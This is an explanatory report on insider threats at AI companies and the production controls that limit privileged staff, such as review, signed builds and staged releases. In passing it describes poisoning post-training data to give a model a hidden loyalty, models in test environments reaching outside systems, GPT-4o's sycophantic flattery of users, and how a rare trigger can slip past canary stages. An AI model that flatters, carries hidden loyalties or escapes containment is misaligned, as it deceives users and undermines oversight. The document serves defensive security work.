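# Insider threats at AI companies: limiting what privileged staff can do in production

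## What privileged staff at an AI company can reach, and how it can go wrong

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their models on computers they control, and the public uses those models over the internet. Some of the companies' employees and contractors can change what a model tells millions of people, copy the model, read users' conversations, or work with versions of it that lack safety filters. Most of these people need at least part of that access to do their jobs. Security professionals call the harm they could do with this access insider threat. Hospitals have had the same problem with patient files, and banks with accounts, since long before AI.

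An insider is an employee, contractor or executive who misuses legitimate access, on purpose or through carelessness. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines the term more broadly as anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's systems, buildings or knowledge, including vendors and repair staff, whether or not they ever do harm. CISA revised its insider threat guide for organisations on 9 September 2026, adding material on AI and remote work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA updates insider threat guide*.

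### Production, weights and prompts

Production means the live systems that serve real users. Engineers build and test elsewhere, and before a change goes live they usually try it in a staging environment, a copy of production without real users. Privileged access is permission to change live systems, read sensitive data or grant permissions to others. Standing access is privileged access that someone holds all the time, not just for one task.

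The model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. During training, developers regularly save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints. Training begins with pre-training on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet. Post-training then uses smaller, mostly private collections of examples and ratings to shape how the model answers and what it refuses.

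Once a model is live, the company steers it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model reads before each conversation. There are also separate safety classifiers, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes as running over a model's inputs and outputs in real time to block prohibited activity, such as writing malware.

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions that a colleague can read, whereas a model's behaviour comes from its training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, stress that a person who slips bad examples into that data leaves no line of code for a reviewer or a scanning tool to flag. The system prompt is an exception because anyone who opens the file can read it, which makes it about the easiest part of an AI system to tamper with and to check.

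### What staff can reach

Changes to live prompts and configuration need no training run, so they take effect quickly. Configuration includes settings such as how long a model reasons before it answers. To cut long delays, Anthropic lowered the default for that setting from high to medium in Claude Code, its programming assistant, on 4 March 2026. Most users had kept the default, so this one change affected most of them. Users complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

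Staff can have different levels of access to a model. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) want companies to count separately the people who can send an internal model queries, those who can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) and those who can reach its weights. They include the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which are easily overlooked and can be copied as easily as those of current models.

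Staff who work on training can also reach the training data and code. An outsider can plant text on public websites, and it may get past the filters into the pre-training data. Post-training data is mostly private, and Banerjee and Aarne conclude that tampering with it generally requires inside access. They also suspect that companies vet it less strictly. The worst result they consider is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in the model to serve a particular person or group.

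Two AI products can differ mainly in their safety filters. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and that additional safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology, let the company offer Fable more widely. An employee who could switch off those safeguards would have access to something close to Mythos, the restricted product.

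Some staff can also read users' conversations. OpenAI tells consumers that a limited number of authorised staff and outside service providers may read their content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, or to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It says it logs all such access. Anthropic has a tighter rule for the conversations it retains from certain business customers, which none of its staff can read by default. A small set of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled path, for example after an automated system flags possible harm, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records each access. These are the companies' own descriptions of their controls, and neither gives the number of people with access.

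Staff also use models that the public does not have. OpenAI had GPT-4 for roughly six months before launching it, according to Delaney and colleagues, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Some models may never be released. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had a model more capable than the ones it sells and no plans to release it. Companies also keep "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual safety filters, so that testers can measure what a model can do when it refuses nothing.

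### Four harms

A control that stops one kind of harm may do nothing about another, so it helps to keep four of them apart.

Unauthorised change means altering a prompt, a setting, a filter, the weights or the training data without permission. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a framework for securing how companies build software, describes the insider version as an authorised individual introducing an unauthorised change. A login check does little to prevent this because the insider is who they claim to be.

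Theft means copying weights, code or data. Once a copy of the weights is outside the company, the thief can train away the model's safety measures, and the company cannot recall the copy.

Snooping means reading users' conversations without a proper reason, whether out of curiosity, for money or over a grudge. It leaves the system unchanged, and the victim may never find out.

Misuse of unrestricted models means using a powerful internal or unfiltered model for something the company would forbid, such as preparing a cyberattack. People who are not senior engineers can do this too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes contractors at data-labelling firms who obtained a key to Mythos Preview and used it outside their assigned work.

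Information security traditionally sorts harms by which of three properties they breach. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and theft and snooping breach it. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or systems without authority, and model integrity is the same property applied to a model, its data and its instructions. Availability means that the service keeps running. Misuse of an unrestricted model does not fit this scheme well, because it can happen without leaking secrets, altering anything or interrupting the service.

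Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies neglect integrity in particular. Outages cost revenue, so companies have a financial incentive to maintain availability. For confidentiality, the research organisation RAND has at least published a framework for protecting model weights. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity.

### Kinds of insider

Malicious insiders intend to do harm. Banerjee and Aarne list people recruited by foreign intelligence services, people motivated by ideology and people with personal grievances. CISA adds employees who want revenge for a missed promotion or a dismissal. What malicious insiders can do depends on their rank. Executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, while junior engineers work directly with the training systems and attract less attention.

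Careless insiders know the rules but ignore them, for example by putting off a security update or losing a storage device. Others may want to follow the rules but are coerced into breaking them. In *Understanding Adversaries*, a chapter of Google's book on building secure systems, Adkins, Huska and Barnason give an example in which a stranger threatens the family of an engineer who holds a website's encryption keys. Background checks before hiring would have found nothing wrong with this engineer.

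Well-meaning staff only marginally fit the definition of an insider threat, because they may break no rule. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that capped the length of its answers, because a new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy. The company had tested the instruction for several weeks and seen no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one measure, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

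These cases need different remedies. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an academic overview, suggests better training and procedures to prevent honest mistakes, and more engagement with workers to reduce negligence. Neither would do much for an engineer whose family is being threatened, who needs a confidential way to ask for help, or a system in which no one can hand over the keys alone.

Outside attackers want the access that insiders have. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden tampering with AI, says that legitimate access makes it easier to poison training data or steal weights, and spares the attacker an elaborate break-in. An attacker can bribe or recruit an employee, or steal the employee's credentials. Adkins and colleagues observe that attackers generally pick the method that works with the fewest resources,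 and that some of the most damaging intelligence operations have relied on basic phishing (tricking someone into giving up a password). The company's computers treat a thief with a working login as the employee, so any limit on what that employee can do also limits the thief.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues consider an insider a serious risk only when that person has the means to cause harm, a motive to do so and an opportunity to do it undetected. They ask AI companies to give regulators evidence on each.

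- Means: how much more an internal model helps with weapons or hacking than public models do, and whether it refuses harmful requests even from authorised staff.
- Motive: how the company vets people for high-risk roles, how often staff break security rules, and how many people its insider-risk process has flagged.
- Opportunity: how many people hold each grade of access, what the company logs, which operations need a second person's approval, and how the controls held up when testers played the insider.

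The paper proposes sending this material to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public description of the defences would help an insider get around them.

Some of this evidence will become less reliable, because each more capable model weakens the argument that insiders lack the means to do harm. Vetting is limited too. The paper acknowledges that even world-class personnel security cannot rule out a foreign agent, and it quotes Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which placed "sophisticated insiders" outside what the company's security standard could then defend against. That leaves opportunity, the factor a company can control most directly.

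The scheme does less to address more ordinary harms. It covers only damage done through internal models, which excludes snooping, and the paper lists a system prompt update among the minor changes that do not by themselves require a new risk report. That exemption is sensible for weapons risks, but editing a prompt takes no special tools, and the edit can reach every user the same day.

### One line, from a laptop to every user

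At a hypothetical company whose assistant has 100 million daily users, an engineer adds one line to the system prompt: "When users ask where to keep their savings, mention Northmere Bank first." The engineer may own shares in the bank, or someone may have threatened the engineer's family. The line may be left over from a test, or the engineer may believe that the company has signed a deal with Northmere. The text is the same in all four cases, and it passes through the following points before it reaches users.

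1. The engineer signs in from a laptop and types the line. A login that demands a physical security key would stop a thief who has only the password. It would not stop the engineer.
2. The engineer submits the line as a proposed change, with a name and a reason attached. Having to write down a reason may be enough to catch the leftover from a test.
3. A colleague reviews it. This is the best chance of all, because the line is in plain English and the obvious question is who agreed to it. The chance disappears if the colleague approves without reading, or if engineers can approve their own changes.
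4. Automated tests run. They catch what somebody thought to test for, and a test of programming skill will not notice a bank. One faulty change to Claude Code in March 2026 got past several human and automated reviews and several layers of tests, as Anthropic acknowledged.
5. Software packages the approved text for release. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* separates the integrity of the source from the integrity of the build, and this is the reason: someone who can tamper at this stage can swap in different text after the review. A check that the released version matches the approved one would expose the swap.
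6. The new version runs in the staging environment. Somebody there would have to ask it about savings.
7. The company releases the change to 1 percent of users, which here means a million people. A sudden rise in mentions of one bank could halt it, if anyone measures such things.
8. The change reaches everyone. From now on the company can only notice and repair. A user complains, a log shows who made the edit, and an engineer restores the old prompt.

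An engineer with standing access to production can skip almost all of this by opening the live prompt, pasting the line and saving it, and the next conversation will begin with Northmere Bank. xAI has attributed notorious answers from its chatbot, Grok, to prompt edits that bypassed proper review.

People disagree about how to handle that shortcut. Some would close it by making production read-only, so that staff can inspect live systems but change them only through a reviewed, automated release. Others want companies to monitor their own staff as closely as they already monitor their users, with logs and automated alerts on what employees do with models and data. A third group worries most about executives who could order any such control switched off, and wants rules that bind those executives and that outsiders can check. A fourth group rejects all three approaches and thinks companies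 should keep access broad, trust the people they hire and focus on fixing mistakes quickly.

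## The case for read-only production

Some security engineers think that no one, however senior or well liked, should be able to change a live system alone. If a company enforces this, its users do not depend on any one employee's honesty, and its managers do not have to guess which engineer might one day have debts, a grudge or a threatened family.

In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues ask engineers to imagine wanting to harm their own employer, and to work out what they could do and whether anyone would notice. They then ask what the worst honest mistake is that someone with the same access could make. The same restriction can address both risks, because an engineer who can delete a database out of spite can also delete it with a typing error.

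The restriction also works when nobody knows the insider's motive. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a release control that limits what an employee can do alone, whether that employee is malicious, has lost a password to an attacker or was given access by accident. Such a control could stop the line about Northmere Bank regardless of why its author wrote it.

### Zero Touch Prod

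Under Zero Touch Prod, Google's version of the idea, every production change must be made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made by a person through an emergency mechanism that leaves an audit record.

Much of the motive for read-only production was to prevent ordinary mistakes. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk by two Google engineers, describes an engineer who means to shut down a service in a cluster with no users but mistypes the cluster's name. Another engineer writes a quick script to delete old data and gets a wildcard wrong, and the script runs on every machine at once because nothing slows it down. The same list of scenarios includes a malicious engineer, who knows how to run a service and therefore how to bring it down.

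Google engineers estimated that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13 percent of outages. They decided which kinds of outage the rule could have affected, applied those criteria to a sample of the company's written post-mortems, and extrapolated to the rest. The book gives the figure as a share of all the outages Google evaluated, while the slides give it as a share of the outages "in scope", which may be a smaller group. Czapiński and Wolafka added that the savings were well above the cost of adoption.

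The 13 percent figure is a company's estimate of the value of its own project, and it concerns outages. An engineer who quietly adds an advertisement to a chatbot causes no outage, so the figure is weak evidence about insider tampering. It is better evidence that a company whose staff are all honest might still want the controls, which helps justify paying for them.

### How a change reaches users

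The first step towards read-only production is to take access away. Google's internal system Borg decides which of the company's machines run which programs. Members of a production role on Borg can read, write and delete the data the role owns, and can run code with its authority. In a June 2024 description of its production controls, Google says it replaces permanent membership of such roles with eligibility. An eligible engineer who needs the role must request it, give a business reason and get another authorised person's approval. Membership then lasts for a limited time, typically less than a day. Most Google staff also have no shell access to production machines, so they cannot log in and run any command they like.

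Engineers who cannot change the live system directly submit their changes as code. They edit a file in a version control system, which keeps every past version along with who changed it and when. Configuration, including system prompts, has to be changed this way too. *Deploying Code*, by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues, another chapter of the Google book, observes that engineers who would never release a program built from their own modified copy may release a setting that way without hesitation.

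A second person then reviews the change. The SLSA framework grades source code on four levels. SLSA's *Source* reserves the highest for organisations whose version control system requires two trusted people, one of whom can be the change's author, to agree to every change to the protected version that releases come from. The approval has to apply to the final text, because otherwise an author could show a colleague a harmless draft and then replace it. An approval given in one project does not count in another.

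Automated tests also run, and a failure blocks the change. The system has to enforce testing, because engineers can ignore a written policy. In SLSA's example, an engineer breaks the company's documented process by submitting a feature with a serious flaw in an untested part. The remedy is for the version control system to reject any change whose tests cover less than 95 percent of the code. Tests are better at catching mistakes than malice, since an insider can usually read them.

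Next, a build system turns the approved source into the package that will run. If engineers do this on their own laptops, they can build the wrong version by accident, and an attacker who controls the laptop can replace the result. Google's build system runs in a locked-down environment, isolated from the people who request builds. With each package it produces a record, called provenance, that lists the source, other inputs and build settings. The record also contains a hash, a short value computed from the package's contents, and the build system signs the record with a secret key. If anyone alters the package afterwards, its hash will no longer match the one in the signed record.

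SLSA's *Build* grades this stage separately:

| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A provenance record for each package | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version. The record is trivial to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build service that isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build, including by insiders |

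Defeating SLSA level 2 requires a deliberate attack, though the attack can be fairly easy. SLSA expects this requirement to deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. A company worried about its own engineers would want level 3, which usually requires substantial changes to an existing build service.

The last step is deployment, when the package starts running on live machines. Spradlin and colleagues want the live environment to check the package itself as well as who asked for its release. It should confirm that the signature on the provenance is genuine, that the fingerprint matches, and that the package satisfies a written policy, for example that it came from reviewed source and passed its tests. At Google, Borg's central controller applies such a policy every time someone asks it to start a program, even if that person is authorized to make the request.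 Except in an emergency, a program that fails the check does not start. Only programs that pass receive the credentials they need to identify themselves to databases and other services.

These steps depend on each other. If the build isn't signed, someone can swap the package after review, and if the package isn't checked at deployment, someone can upload a different one directly. For the same reason, all releases have to pass through this check, and the machines behind it must reject instructions from anywhere else.

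Google runs this check on a large scale. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) report in *How Google Does It* that Google's Borg system launches more than four billion containers (self-contained software packages) a week. They recommend that other companies start with a trial mode that records what the check would have blocked, then require a signature from the build system, and add further conditions later. Google now keeps the trial mode short for its own new projects because it left the operations team fixing problems instead of preventing them.

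The design has spread beyond Google, though unevenly. *Kube Policies BinauthZ*, by the payments company Block, describes a similar signature check the company built for Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system that does roughly what Borg does. Kubernetes on its own will run a package whether or not anyone has reviewed it. *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*, a talk from June 2024, said that engineers commonly need to touch production every day, even at companies with strong security programmes.

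### Restarts, repairs and reading

Some work on live systems is not a release. Servers need restarting, and now and then somebody has to stop a program that is misbehaving. For this Google uses safe proxies, programs that stand between staff and the live system and pass on only permitted commands. The live system refuses direct connections. Google gives the example of an engineer who wants to stop a program running on Borg:

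1. The engineer sends the command to the proxy from a workstation, and the proxy logs it.
2. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to the group allowed to use that tool.
3. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from someone in a group of senior administrators.
4. Once approval arrives, the proxy runs the command and returns the result.

The third step is multi-party authorization, in which software blocks a sensitive action until at least one other person approves it. Google requires approval for deleting files, for example, but not for listing how much memory a service uses. Barrett and colleagues recommend asking for approval of actions that are as narrow as possible, because a colleague who approves one specific command knows what will happen, which isn't true of approving a day's membership of a powerful group. They also recommend tying each request to a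 support ticket or fault report. Software can then check that the ticket exists, and even that a customer record someone opened belongs to the customer who complained.

Proxies cost money to maintain, and if one fails, nobody can get through it, so Google runs several copies. Mistakes in the policy file can let the wrong people in. A proxy is also an obvious target for attackers, so Google's proxies run each command under the identity of the person who requested it and have no special privileges of their own.

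Taken literally, read-only production does nothing to prevent theft or snooping, because anyone who can read the weights can copy them. Google's controls also restrict reading. Its proxies require approval for access to data, as they do for other risky commands, and Czapiński and Wolafka describe limits on the scope and rate of queries to prevent bulk scraping of user data. An AI company that copied only the release process would make its system prompt much harder to tamper with, but would leave its weights and its users' conversations as exposed as before.

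Separating duties in this way is also established practice outside Google. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it in Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Under control AC-5, on separation of duties, organisations should identify the duties that one person should not combine and set permissions accordingly. NIST gives the example that people who administer access should not also administer the audit logs. Under control CM-5, on access restrictions for change, organisations should define, approve and enforce limits on who can change a system. Enhancements to CM-5 add dual authorisation for selected changes and restrict the privilege of changing production. NIST does not explain how to build these controls, so Google's published designs are more useful for engineering.

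### Keeping tests away from live systems

Staff also need an adequate test environment. Barrett and colleagues warn that people without one will test in production and get around any controls in their way. Czapiński and Wolafka list tests accidentally run against production among the causes of outages.

A test environment needs its own accounts and credentials, so that its logins and keys don't work in production. A badly written test can then overwrite only test data. The data should be separate too. Barrett and colleagues discuss a keyboard app whose analysts want to study how people use it. Without a proper test set-up, the company ends up giving the analysts access to everybody's raw data, often with permission to change it, when anonymised data or test accounts might have been enough.

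Google divides its machines into isolated pools. Services that everything else depends on, such as the one that manages identities, run on dedicated machines. Programs that handle user data run on production machines, and programs that have met no particular security requirement run only on development machines. But Google lets some supporting programs that have passed its checks run on either production or development machines, because strict isolation would leave too many machines idle.

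Finally, the only route from test to live systems should be a proposed change that goes through the usual review and release process. Other routes can appear by accident. Spradlin and colleagues imagine a setting that controls which internal system the public part of a service uses, and an engineer who points it at a test version. Real users would then be using software that nobody meant them to see.

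In summer 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models in test environments had reached real systems outside those environments. Blocking such routes by default is safer than closing them one at a time because nobody has to anticipate every one. In a company-wide security effort that began in April, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. It did not say how many such accounts remain.

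### An illustration: 200 people with write access

Suppose that 200 people at an AI company can change production directly, and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of abusing this access in any given year. Both numbers are invented. If the 200 act independently, the chance that none of them abuses it in a year is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent. The company therefore has about an 18 percent chance of at least one abuse a year, even though it would be right to trust each person individually.

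Czapiński and Wolafka made the same calculation for honest mistakes, assuming each engineer has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a major outage. The chance that at least one of them does so is below 1.4 percent for a team of 14 and above 75 percent for 1,400 engineers, the number needed to run 100 services.

A company can reduce the risk by reviewing changes or by giving fewer people access. If review misses 30 percent of bad changes, each person's chance of getting one through falls from 0.1 to 0.03 percent.

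| Arrangement | Yearly chance of at least one successful abuse |
|---|---|
| 200 people with direct access, no review | 18.1% |
| 200 people, all changes reviewed | 5.8% |
| 10 people with direct access, no review | 1.0% |
| 10 people, all changes reviewed | 0.3% |
| 10 people with direct access, 190 others whose changes go through review | 6.5% |

The other 190 people may still need to propose changes to do their jobs, so cutting the group to 10 looks better on these figures, compared with review, than it would be in practice. If they can still propose changes, the last row applies, at 6.5 percent, and most of the remaining risk comes from bad changes that reviewers miss. Cutting direct access removes the easiest way to do harm, and after that the quality of review matters most.

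The calculation assumes that people abuse their access independently of each other, which is doubtful. A round of layoffs or a bitter political dispute can turn many employees against a company at once, and a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one engineer may well try to recruit another. Suppose that abuse happens only in bad years, that one year in ten is bad, and that each person's chance of abusing their access in such a year is 1 percent. The average annual chance per person is still 0.1 percent. The chance of at least one abuse in a given year drops from 18 to about 9 percent, but the chance that two or more people abuse their access in the same year rises from 1.7 to 6 percent, and two-person approval depends on that chance staying small.

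The estimate that reviewers miss 30 percent of malicious changes is even less certain. Reviewers mostly see honest mistakes, and a miss rate based on those would be too low, because a malicious author chooses the wording, the timing and often the reviewer. If reviewers missed 90 percent of deliberately disguised changes, the yearly risk for 200 people would be 16.5 percent, hardly lower than with no review. An insider who can pass off a rejected change as a mistake can also try again. At a 30 percent miss rate, three independent attempts give about a two in three chance that at least one gets through.

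However, review probably deters some people from trying at all, because the change carries their name and a colleague has to check it. The calculation leaves out this deterrent effect. It is useful for comparing arrangements, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### Reviewers who do not read, and reviewers who collude

The obvious weakness of this design is that a reviewer can click "approve" without reading the change. A working draft of SLSA's threat list includes blind approval, tricked reviewers and collusion as threats that SLSA does not currently address. SLSA can establish that two people approved a change, but not whether either of them thought about it.

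Review software can partly help by showing a change in a form that people can judge, for example by displaying an image instead of the file's raw contents. Keeping changes small also makes them easier to read. Barrett and colleagues are more concerned with social pressure, because an engineer may feel unable to refuse a request from a manager or from someone standing over the desk. They consider the system of little value if the people involved cannot really say no. They suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful request to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent audit some or all of the approvals.

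A reviewer can easily check one line about Northmere Bank, but not a few thousand lines of code on a Friday afternoon. The argument for keeping access broad depends largely on how much careful review a company has time for.

Collusion is harder to deal with. A company can require more reviewers or more senior ones, but SLSA warns of diminishing returns, and each extra approver gives the others another reason not to read what they approve. Still, two-person approval forces a would-be saboteur who could otherwise act alone to recruit a colleague, who may refuse and report the attempt.

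One person can sometimes fill both roles in a two-person review. In one of SLSA's examples, somebody proposes a change from one account and approves it from another. Someone who controls an automated account with review rights can do the same, which matters more now that AI agents write a great deal of code. If an engineer tells an agent to write a change and then approves it, two accounts are involved but only one person. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so its strictest source level would still require a second human. It lets organisations permanently exempt trusted automation, but only if no single person can influence that automation, so an agent that follows one engineer's instructions would not qualify.

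Requiring a second person's approval may not stop an attacker who steals logins. Barrett and colleagues point out that in a large company both approvers usually work on the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one can perhaps break into the other and approve the change from there. They propose requiring the person making a sensitive request to confirm it on a separate, hardened phone. This stops an attacker who controls the office computers but not a dishonest engineer, who has the phone, so they recommend combining it with a second person's approval.

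### The people who run the release system

Someone has to administer the software that enforces all this. In one of SLSA's examples, a code repository's administrator switches off the review requirement, pushes a change and switches the requirement back on. The people who operate the source control platform are more dangerous. According to SLSA, they can bypass a project's controls, change how the platform behaves and access its signing keys, which would let them forge the evidence that every later check relies on.

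This objection is the most serious of the three, because one such person can undo the protection against everyone else. Spradlin and colleagues call locking down the automated system the most challenging step, but their chapter does not cover the details. Their general advice is to look for every way an administrator could make a change without review, and to require a second person's involvement in each.

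Google's rules also apply to the staff who administer them. Any change to the policy that says what may run as a given service must go through code review. The strictest controls cover the services on which all others depend, including identity management, and even emergency access to these requires a colleague's approval. SLSA suggests that customers ask a platform's operator roughly how many people have administrator access, whether their actions need two approvals, and what the logs record. These would be good questions for an AI company too. NIST's advice to separate access management from log management also helps, because an administrator who can do anything except edit the logs will at least leave a trace.

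Google makes a very narrow exception to its principle that no one can act alone. Its access system could break in a way that locks out the people who could repair it, so the company keeps a set of keys that let one person log in to machines alone. It stores the keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records the complete session whenever someone uses them.

Another exception matters more for AI companies. Google says that iterative development of machine learning code is poorly suited to human review before deployment, since researchers run and adjust experiments too often for a colleague to approve each one. Google has "alternative controls" for this work, but its account of Binary Authorization does not describe them. The design therefore gives AI companies a detailed example of how to protect the service that delivers answers to users, but much less guidance on protecting the experiments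 that produce the model.

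## Staged releases and supervised emergency fixes

A staged rollout slows the spread of a bad change that gets past its reviewer. The company first releases a change to a small share of users, called the canary, and widens the release only if measurements stay normal. Users who still have the old version serve as the control group.

Companies release changes in stages because tests never quite match real use. Most of Google's incidents begin with the release of a new program or configuration, according to Google's *Canarying Releases*. In its example, a new version fails on 20 percent of the requests it receives, but because it gets only 5 percent of the traffic, just 1 percent of all requests fail, instead of 20 percent without the canary. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report that the navigation app Waze expects canary releases to prevent a quarter of its incidents. Like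 Google's 13 percent for Zero Touch Prod, that is a company's own estimate, and it concerns accidents.

### Stages, measurements and waiting times

AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud computing business, described its release process in comments to NIST. An approved change first goes through several test environments, the last of which has the same settings and alarms as production. In the next, "one-box" stage, the new version runs on the smallest possible unit, such as a single virtual machine, alongside the old one. AWS then releases the change across its regions in waves.

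The software waits between stages. Graphite's *how amazon deploys code* gives the typical minimums as one hour after each one-box stage, 12 hours after the first regional wave, and two to four hours after each later one. Waiting is useless if nobody uses the new version, so Amazon's teams also set a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests of a particular kind. A hundred requests will almost certainly trigger a fault that affects one request in ten, but they have only about a 1 percent chance of triggering one that affects one in 10,000.

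Google recommends choosing at most a dozen measurements, ranked by how well they indicate problems that users would notice. Error rates and response times are good choices for a website, but processor use is a poor one because it can rise without affecting users and so cause false alarms. Operators who get too many false alarms start to ignore the canary or switch it off. Google also advises against running several canaries at once, since engineers may not be able to tell which change caused a problem.

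Engineers compare the canary with the control group over the same period, because a comparison with last week could reflect other changes since then. *Canary analysis* (2018), an article in acmqueue, explains that Google's automated tool tests only whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control group, not whether either is healthy. The tool therefore can't help find a harmful change that has already reached everyone, since both groups have it.

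If the canary does much worse, software stops the release and restores the previous version. This automatic rollback does not work for every change. For instance, a new version may save data in a format that the old one cannot read. Before approving a change, Amazon's reviewers therefore check whether the company could undo it safely.

AWS puts configuration and feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a service on and off, through the same stages and automatic rollback as its code, on the grounds that a bad setting can do just as much damage. The same reasoning applies to system prompts, which are also easy to stage because the company only has to start some conversations with the new text and the rest with the old. The obstacle is the time that staging takes. Google points out that a team releasing 20 times a day cannot give each change a long canary, and people who edit prompts will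 be tempted to release changes that often.

### How much a stage catches

Suppose the line about Northmere Bank passes review at a company whose assistant handles 10 million conversations a day. One conversation in 10,000 asks where to keep savings, so after full release the line would corrupt 1,000 conversations a day. Most users would not suspect anything, so assume each affected conversation has a 5 percent chance of being flagged, by the user or by software.

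If a stage exposes *n* conversations to a change, a fraction *f* of them are faulty, and each faulty one is flagged with probability *d*, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ, which is very close to 1 − e^(−*nfd*). A one-day stage at 1 percent exposes 100,000 conversations, of which about 10 are faulty. On average, this produces half a flag, and the chance of catching the fault is 39 percent. A one-day stage at 10 percent produces an average of five flags and raises the chance to over 99 percent.

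The company could also keep the stage at 1 percent for a week, which would expose 700,000 conversations and give a 97 percent chance of a flag. Or it could improve its measurement. A program that counted how often the assistant names particular banks might raise the chance of flagging each faulty conversation from 5 to 50 percent. A day at 1 percent would then be as likely to produce a flag as a day at 10 percent without the program.

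These figures overstate detection because they count any flag as a catch, and users also flag good answers. If they flag one ordinary conversation in 10,000, a 10 percent stage produces about 100 flags a day, give or take 10, even without a fault. An extra five will not stand out. To catch the fault, somebody has to read the complaints and notice that five mention the same bank.

Now suppose the insider wants to mislead one particular person. The insider wants the assistant to recommend Northmere only to a user who mentions managing a certain city's pension fund, which happens once in 10 million conversations.

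| One day at | Conversations exposed | Chance of a flag, fault in 1 of 10,000 | Chance of a flag, fault in 1 of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of traffic | 100,000 | 39% | 0.05% |
| 10% of traffic | 1 million | 99.3% | 0.5% |
| 100% of traffic | 10 million | almost 100% | 4.9% |

Even after full release, the first flag would take 20 days on average. If a one-day stage at 10 percent produces no flags, we can rule out with 95 percent confidence only faults more common than about 1 in 17,000 conversations. An insider can also reduce the chance of detection during the rollout to zero by choosing a trigger that cannot occur until after it ends.

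Staging therefore protects against mistakes and crude tampering, but does almost nothing to stop a targeted change. A reviewer could still spot the condition that triggers such a change if it is in a system prompt, but not if it is in the weights.

### Two accidents

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a configuration update for Falcon, the security software it sells, which runs on customers' computers. The update was meant to gather data on new attack techniques, but it crashed the Windows machines that received it. CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

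Windows crashed because the definition for this type of update listed 21 inputs, while the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. The mismatch went unnoticed for months, partly because the tests and earlier updates had a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the 21st position, so the program never needed the missing value. One of the July updates did need it, and the program tried to read past the end of its list. CrowdStrike had a tool for checking such updates, but according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the tool was also designed for 21 inputs.

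CrowdStrike was already releasing new versions of its program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Configuration content, which the company needed to send out quickly in response to new attacks, did not go through these stages. CrowdStrike says it trusted the next configuration update partly because four earlier ones of the same type had worked.

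A canary of a few hundred machines would very probably have been enough to reveal the fault, because a crashed computer is very easy to notice. CrowdStrike now sends such content to a canary first and then to successively larger groups, waiting after each step, and lets customers decide when to receive it.

A fast rollback cannot undo every kind of damage. Withdrawing the CrowdStrike update protected machines that had not yet received it but did not revive those that had already crashed. The number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike did not return to about 99 percent of its earlier level until 29 July, ten days later.

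In April 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o even though it had first tried the update on a small group. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing didn't stop this. The company gave the new model to a small number of users, and their ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. But people often like being flattered, so these measurements could make a sycophantic model look better than its predecessor. The company had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the model's training, which may have made it more flattering. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said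 that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it trusted the users' response.

The arithmetic above holds only if a faulty conversation is more likely than a normal one to raise a flag. Here it may have been less likely, in which case a larger test group would have given OpenAI more confidence in the wrong answer. The company has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good, and to give its testers' impressions more weight.

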